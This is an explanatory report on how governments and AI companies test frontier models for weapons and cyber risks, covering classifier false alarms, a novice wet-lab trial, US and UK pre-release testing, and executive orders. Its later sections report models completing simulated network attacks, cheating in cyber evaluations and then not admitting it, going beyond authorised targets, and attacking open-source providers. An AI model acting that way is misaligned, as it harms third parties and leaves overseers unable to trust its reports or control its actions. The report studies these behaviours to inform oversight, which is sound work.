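Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare enough. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, of which one is truly dangerous. Its classifier detects 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The company should then expect 0.95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous is:

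*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With these numbers the result is about one in 10,500. Improving detection to 100% would hardly change it, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would leave only about 100 false alarms. At a rate of 3.5%, which the published test of Anthropic's classifier could not rule out, there would be 350,000 false alarms.

If reading each flagged conversation takes ten minutes, 10,000 of them take one employee roughly a year. Reviewers who see thousands of harmless conversations in a row may also miss the dangerous one. A second automated step, such as Anthropic's summaries, is therefore important. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones (again, invented numbers), a reviewer would have about 100 conversations to read, which would take two or three days. There would be a 90% chance that the dangerous one was among them. This assumes that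 the second step does not make the same mistakes as the first. A user who hides their purpose behind innocent language might get past both.

The example also treats each conversation as a separate event. Someone seriously seeking a weapon would probably ask many questions over weeks, so a company could learn more by reviewing whole accounts rather than single conversations. Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than one, though a nuclear engineering student's account would also be flagged several times.

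Deciding which flagged conversations to report to the government is also difficult. If the company in the example forwarded every flag, officials would receive 10,000 private conversations, almost all from people with ordinary reasons to ask, and would still have to find the one that mattered. If it forwarded only those that its own reviewers found alarming, it would be relying on people who lack the classified knowledge needed to judge. As a compromise, the company might send doubtful exchanges without the user's identity and reveal it only if specialists with security clearance confirm the concern. Anthropic's account gives no rule for when the company tells the government about a user.

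Any such reporting also depends on a working relationship between the company and the government. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave this order to all federal agencies on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, among the federal sites where Claude was available. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) quotes an agency spokesperson who said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology.

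The president allowed six months for the phase-out. NNSA needs access to Claude to test whether it is dangerous, so an order to stop using the company's products could also end the tests. The dispute was about military use and surveillance, and neither side had complained about the nuclear work.

### The Commerce and Energy memorandum

The US government also has an arrangement for classified testing that does not depend on one company. The Departments of Commerce and Energy signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* in July and August 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024) dates the announcement to 30 October. The agreement divides the work according to what each department knows and whom it deals with.

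The Department of Energy leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and carries out both kinds of test for chemical and biological threats before and after a model's release. The Department of Commerce, through the institute that later became CAISI, leads unclassified tests across a wider range, including cyber threats and loss of control over AI systems. Commerce also negotiates with companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, so a company can deal with a civilian agency while weapons laboratories do the sensitive testing.

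The Department of Energy's announcement named classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks as a key focus. In November 2024 the government also set up a taskforce, TRAINS, to coordinate research and testing on national security risks. The AI institute chaired it, and the department lists itself and ten of its laboratories among the initial members.

The legal basis for these arrangements is weak. The memorandum binds neither department and transfers no money between them. It expires after five years, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. Energy may share classified results only with Commerce staff who have the right clearance and a need to know. The memorandum also does not specify what a company learns after a classified test. A developer might hear that its model gave a dangerous answer but not which part was dangerous, and would then struggle to fix the model. NNSA's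 shareable indicators solved a version of this problem for nuclear risks, but the memorandum contains no equivalent for biology.

Classified testing also needs a computing environment that protects both the government's data and the company's model. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA, working with Amazon Web Services, has authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data. NNSA announced it for a federal programme of AI-assisted science, but similar facilities could host tests of commercial models. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said in the same report that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI.

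Classified knowledge probably helps less in biology than in nuclear physics. Governments have kept much of the knowledge of bomb design within a few institutions, whereas biologists publish most of their methods because medicine depends on them. Much of the remaining difficulty is practical, such as keeping cells free of contamination or noticing that they look unhealthy. A written test cannot easily measure whether a model gives someone these skills, even if the people who write it have full security clearance.

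### Can a model teach a novice to work in a laboratory?

A more direct method is to put beginners in a laboratory and see how far they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between 26 June and 22 August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

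The organisers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using such models before being assigned to a group. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

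The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. Growing cells was the only task where AI seemed to help noticeably. 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at it, against 55.3% of those without, though this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It passed the threshold among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

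Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was only 1.32, with a similarly wide interval, so small gains on each task did not appear to multiply over the sequence. People with AI did get further, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers tracked.

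The combined estimate deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues devised it after they knew that few people had finished. They had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group, so they also expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Because actual completion rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives good evidence against a dramatic effect but rather poor evidence against a moderate one.

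The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum's member companies have an interest in a reassuring result. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and staff from several AI developers helped with the study's design and operations. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over design or conduct. More usefully, they registered the main measure in advance, made their analysis code public, and had the samples judged by staff who did not know which group had produced them. These precautions would make it hard to bias the result, but they do not remove every influence on how the organisers framed the question.

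The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end of the study, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and users may have become better at questioning the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

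The setting also differed from a real attempt. The participants' task was easier because they had a well-equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials. In a real attempt, suppliers of made-to-order DNA can refuse suspicious customers, though the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that existing American rules do not bind all of them. The task was harder because the participants worked alone for eight weeks and could not study at home. A determined group with some training might have more time and be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

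### Test scores, trials and company thresholds

The same generation of models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology. The trial suggests several reasons why this did not carry over to the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include what the model needs to know. A beginner may leave out a crucial detail, fail to notice a wrong answer, or not know what to ask next. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

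Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so underuse was probably not the only problem.

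A trial like this takes too long for companies to wait for one before every release. The laboratory work took eight weeks and the results appeared six months later, by which time developers had released newer models. Companies rely instead on voluntary frameworks, which set out how a company will judge dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will apply. CSET notes, for example, that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical risks. A company may decide that a model has crossed a threshold because the model does well on expert tests, or because the company cannot rule out that the model would help an attacker.

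This difference matters when reading the test results in the system cards of 2026. Hong and colleagues cite the February 2026 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 among their examples of strong performance on knowledge tests, and warn that such performance may overstate a model's effect on physical laboratory work. But the trial does not show that companies are wrong to be cautious. It measured the average benefit of older models to beginners, whereas a company has to consider its newest model and its most capable malicious user. Because the interval runs up to 2.62, a company can reasonably say that it cannot exclude meaningful help. The interval gives much less support to a claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist.

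There is no agreement on how much help to a beginner should count as serious, so two companies could look at the same evidence and reach different decisions. The Belfer Center describes company frameworks as useful but not standardised, and vulnerable to competitive pressure. According to CSET, a company that finds its model is over a threshold may release it anyway if it expects a competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, to release something similar. Neither the classified tests nor the wet-lab trial can prevent this, because both leave the release decision with the company.

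The trial could still be more useful to a rival state than the classified tests, because it used harmless materials and a published method. A Chinese laboratory could repeat it with Chinese models and compare the results without either government revealing a weapons secret.

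## Testing models before release: the US and UK institutes

The laboratory trial measured models that companies had already released. CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain, both government bodies, evaluate models before the public can use them, which is called pre-release testing. A government that learns of a dangerous capability a few weeks early can warn the owners of vulnerable networks or press the company for better safeguards. Other states may also find a government tester's account of a model easier to believe than the developer's, provided that the tests are sound and the testers can publish unfavorable results.

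### The agreements

Britain set up its institute after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The Biden administration created an American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In April 2024 the two governments announced that the institutes would work together, as FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reports.

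The American institute signed its first agreements with developers that August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study with each company how to measure and reduce risks, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements are not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would not be breaking the law.

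In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main work had changed little, since CAISI would still negotiate voluntary agreements, evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies. Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, thought the change was more substantial. The original institute was supposed to work with universities and civil society as well as companies. Her *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) points out that CAISI's new mission was to be industry's main point of contact, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international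 AI standards.

These duties give CAISI a conflict of interest abroad, though they need not make its tests worse. A foreign regulator who reads CAISI's finding that an American model is safe knows that CAISI is also supposed to protect American companies from foreign regulators.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

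### What CAISI receives and who sees the results

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses a request, testers cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the capability or its safeguards blocked the answer. Safeguards can also fail, and someone who stole the weights could train them away. Tests on models with reduced or no safeguards therefore measure roughly the worst case. They reveal much less about what an ordinary customer could get the released version to do, which testers can measure only by attacking its safeguards.

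The agreements allow CAISI to test models in classified settings and to keep assessing them after release. Staff from other agencies may take part, and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. TRAINS began with members from the Energy Department (and its laboratories), the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says TRAINS had more than ten member agencies by May 2026, and lists conventional military capabilities among the taskforce's subjects.

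Through this membership, an agency that spies on foreign networks may see a powerful hacking model, without its safeguards, before the model goes on sale. NIST says the taskforce's purpose is to manage risks and maintain American leadership, and mentions no offensive use, but a Chinese official would find it hard to rule out such use.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That total covers tests before and after release, and NIST does not break it down or name the models. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" as one aim of the agreements but does not describe any change a company made as a result of the tests. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that CAISI gets access and does a good deal of testing, but they have much less evidence of whether the testing has changed a release.

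### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI has published more about its methods, and its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview show what an evaluation involves. The institute has measured cyber capabilities since 2023, first by questioning chatbots and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* counts 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

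These challenges test one skill at a time. An intruder in a company's network has to combine many skills, remember what has already worked and recover from mistakes. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

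The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Performance was still improving when the attempts reached the token limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better.

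The simulation was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, much of the usual security software was missing, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computing sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

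A month later the institute had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three attempts.

The institute pointed out that a capability could jump without a new model release. Agreements that promise access to "major new models" may not cover such a jump. If a company gives the testers one checkpoint and releases a later one, the published result may describe a weaker model than the one customers receive.

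### What ten attempts can show

It is tempting to say that the newer checkpoint was twice as good. Ten attempts are too few to establish that, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time will sometimes succeed three times in ten and sometimes six. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval is:

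(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly with small samples. If a model failed all ten attempts, the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0% for its success rate, even though ten attempts are too few to show that the model would always fail. The Wilson intervals for the British results are as follows.

| Model | Simulation | Completed | 95% interval |
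|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap considerably. If both had the same chance of success and completed nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, the testers would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that comparison would use about 8.4 billion tokens.

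Completion rates are also very sensitive to small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to finish the whole attack 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this sensitivity makes the average number of steps completed a useful second measure. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which is a more informative comparison than three completions against none. "Cooling Tower" adds some evidence that the newer checkpoint really had improved, since the earlier one never finished it.

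For some decisions the exact success rate hardly matters. One completed attack proves that the model can carry it out, which is enough to justify telling companies to update their software. An attacker can also try more than once. With a 30% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83%, and even at the bottom of the interval it is about 44%. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because a real defender might notice the first failure.

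Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. The British results are consistent with the benchmark comparison. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and attackers may take months to exploit a new tool or may not reveal that they have. It is still a fair reason not to treat success in an undefended simulation as a forecast of damage.

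UK AISI also estimates how fast models' cyber capabilities are growing. It assigns each of its narrower tasks the time a human expert would need, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean roughly a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the institute does not know whether they mark a new trend.

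The estimate is becoming less reliable as the models improve. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a figure. It is building harder simulations with active defenders. These will require specialists and money, and will need replacing if progress continues at a similar speed.

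### Attacks that nobody asked for

In the network simulation, Mythos Preview attacked because the testers told it to. A model that attacks without being told to is a different danger, and a foreign government could easily mistake such an attack for sabotage.

In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, by doing something outside the task or something the testers had explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Testers who recorded only whether a model reached its goal would have counted some of these runs as successes. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash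 Kapoor, who has co-written a paper on evaluating agents, makes the same point using the example of a flight booking, where the final reservation may be correct but only the full record of steps will reveal a serious mistake made along the way.

The institute published its most worrying result in September, from its tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the institute found that the model took a range of malicious actions in simulated environments, including attacks on providers of open-source software. The essay treats this as strong evidence of misalignment, meaning that the model does not reliably act as its developers intend.

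Astra did much better in OpenAI's own test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, which calls Astra the company's most aligned model.

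*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI removed particular bad behaviours without fixing their causes. Its evidence is that Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks to two- or threefold in more realistic work settings. A general improvement in behaviour could also show up more strongly in one test than in another, so the essay goes too far in calling this pattern difficult to explain any other way. But the suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI designed its evaluation around a known incident and had good reason to train against similar ones.

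Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs in the British tests and went beyond its target in 48% of runs in OpenAI's. The figures differ because the two tests set different tasks and counted different things, so a single percentage means little on its own. A government that relied on OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra had solved the problem, which is probably the best argument so far for having a second tester.

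### CAISI's independence

CAISI has become less able to fill that role publicly. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety performance of certain AI systems.

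Two former officials also told the news agency that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, which pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He also thinks officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions. That would be hard for some of the testing, because a presidential order of June 2026 classified even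 the threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. But CAISI could keep technical details secret and still publish which models it tested, how many attempts it made and whether the developer fixed the problems it found.

Others reply that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because an office with $10 million, no permanent head and no power to delay a release may achieve little by being independent. If its staff find something alarming in a model due for release next week, direct access to the White House may be the fastest way to get the company's attention. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

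The reply is more convincing about influence inside the government than about trust outside it. More money would help CAISI run 42 attempts instead of ten, but foreign readers would still want to know whether it could publish an unwelcome result. The Associated Press reports no case in which anyone changed a finding. Publication also seems to have stopped before the new reporting line began, so the White House arrangement may not be the cause. But while CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed a finding.

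CAISI also faces competition from private evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted. The companies have promised to place some of these evaluators inside their organizations, but they can limit what the evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what government testing is for if the largest developers choose their own examiners. One answer is classified testing, which is the hardest part of CAISI's work to replace because private firms cannot normally do it. The public is also least likely to see this part of the work.

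UK AISI is not fully independent either. It belongs to a government that wants good relations with American AI companies, and it relies on those companies for early access to their models, which it could lose by publishing a harsh report. Its findings on Astra are some evidence that it will publish harsh findings despite that risk.

### The dispute over who tests first

The American institute announced the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024, shortly before hosting the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network brought together institutes and government offices from ten founding members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. Members can compare methods and try to reproduce each other's results, which would help with problems such as the conflicting findings on Astra. But the network has no models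 of its own to test, so access before release still depends on what each institute can arrange with the developers, most of which are American.

The US government made that dependence clear in September 2026. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and the administration official called it "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard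 as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Earlier that month, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete stressed that the institute still received some of the world's most capable models before release, and had tested Astra. The institute may have received Astra after the Americans had finished with it, which would fit the policy the official described, but none of these reports gives the order of the tests.

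The administration's stated reason was that it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A short delay on these grounds is defensible. Whoever has a model that finds software flaws can exploit those that others have not yet repaired, and each additional organisation that holds the model is another place it could be stolen from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so securing American systems first leaves British ones exposed for longer, particularly if the company releases the model on schedule and British testers lose most of their time with it. A British government spokesperson made a milder version of this point, telling the press that the risks "do not stop at national borders".

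The request would have done more damage because CAISI, the American centre, had stopped publishing, which left UK AISI as the main government source of public findings about American frontier models. If UK AISI had lost early access permanently, other countries would have had to rely largely on the developers' own system cards until after release. For Astra, they would have read in the system card that the model never exceeded its authorised target.

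The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October report in the Telegraph that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would keep its access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

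Neither government described a written guarantee. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. The companies' agreements with the testers are voluntary and the White House had only made a request, so Britain could lose its access again without anyone breaking a law or treaty.

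## June 2026: voluntary early access, then a suspension

The White House had spent months influencing who received the most capable models first before it asked developers to withhold models from British testers. Anthropic had begun the practice of giving models to partners first in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary version of this procedure that included the government. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to two newer Anthropic models.

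### A head start for defenders

Anthropic named eleven other organisations as launch partners in its programme, *Project Glasswing*, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

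Attackers and defenders look for software flaws in much the same way. A model reads the code, identifies places where an unexpected input might make the program misbehave, and writes a short test to check. A defender can use the test to show that the flaw needs repair, but an attacker can develop it into a break-in. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at this to its general ability to understand and change complex software, which suggests that a developer could not easily remove the dangerous abilities without making the model a worse programmer.

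After a flaw is discovered, though, defenders have far more to do than attackers, who need only one flaw that still works. Defenders have to confirm the flaw, tell the software's maintainers, wait for a patch and persuade every user to install it. Attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw. Early access gives defenders time for these steps, as long as no attacker has a similar model.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the two months to 2 June. Far fewer may have been repaired, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The company still added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and some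 might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic therefore had to decide whose systems would become safer first. The government has a good reason to take part in that decision. An AI company can judge which software is widely used, but an intelligence agency may know which power company a foreign intelligence service is already trying to hack.

### The executive order of 2 June

SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order in May, apparently after several technology executives objected. Under the earlier draft, developers would have given the government access up to 90 days before release, according to Politico. The signed version reduced this to 30 days, which is probably enough for automated cyber tests but not for a study like the laboratory trial with beginners, which took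 eight weeks.

The text of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals only with cyber capabilities. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a set of secret tests) and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks and is unrelated to CAISI.

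The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model "to other trusted partners", organisations that receive a model before its wider release. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The public may wait longer than the 30 days because the partner release comes first. The order doesn't specify how long the partner stage lasts, how to resolve a disagreement over who should be a partner, or what happens if the government finds something alarming.

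A separate provision gave the Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, a body that collects reports from many parties and passes them to those who must act. It is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches should come first. Without it, 200 organisations that scan the same open-source program could each report the same flaw to its few maintainers. Companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and there is little public evidence of how well the clearinghouse has worked.

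The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. But Levi, Ridgway and their colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline to participate may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or joining the trusted partners. For a company with a large federal business, that disadvantage could matter more than a modest fine.

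The agencies met the 60-day deadline and talks on the next steps were under way, according to an unnamed White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then the government had already acted outside the framework.

### An earlier design for reporting dangerous capabilities

Two years before the order, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, after interviewing 66 experts. They adapted it from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In their version, a "finder" privately reports a model's dual-use capability to a coordinator, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on them.

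| | O’Brien and colleagues | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers, independent researchers and other finders | Developers that choose to take part |
| To whom | The model's developer and a legally protected coordinator, ideally in government | Federal agencies, with the NSA director deciding whether a model is covered |
| Trigger | Evidence of a dangerous ability in unconventional weapons, cyberattack or evading human control | A developer's approach to the government, then a classified cyber threshold |
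| Who acts | Agencies with assigned subjects, developers and other companies | The government and jointly chosen partners |
| What the clearinghouse handles | Reports of what models can do | Flaws in software |
| Obligation | Mandatory and voluntary routes | Voluntary |

The two clearinghouses do different jobs. If a company discovered that its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, its report would fall outside the scope of the June order's clearinghouse. The company could still tell CAISI under its testing agreement, but the order does not name an agency that would have to respond. O'Brien and his co-authors wanted the president or Congress to appoint a lead agency for each subject in advance, because unclear responsibility was one of the gaps they had found.

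The order also provides no way to report a problem with someone else's model, an omission that became important within days. Under the 2024 proposal, an outside researcher would tell both the developer and the coordinator, so that the developer could start on a fix while the government assessed the danger.

The 2024 design has its own weakness, which is the trigger for reporting. Many of the experts thought definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything, or withhold reports that might not be legally protected. A numerical threshold is clearer, at least to the officials who know it.

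O'Brien and colleagues also write that, after receiving a report, a government could add export controls, warn friendly states, or credibly signal that it does not intend to turn the capability into a weapon. For comparison, they cite the annual reports that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention must submit about their facilities. The June order provides for nothing like this, so it does not ease any suspicion that the NSA's seat on the TRAINS taskforce may already arouse abroad.

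### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

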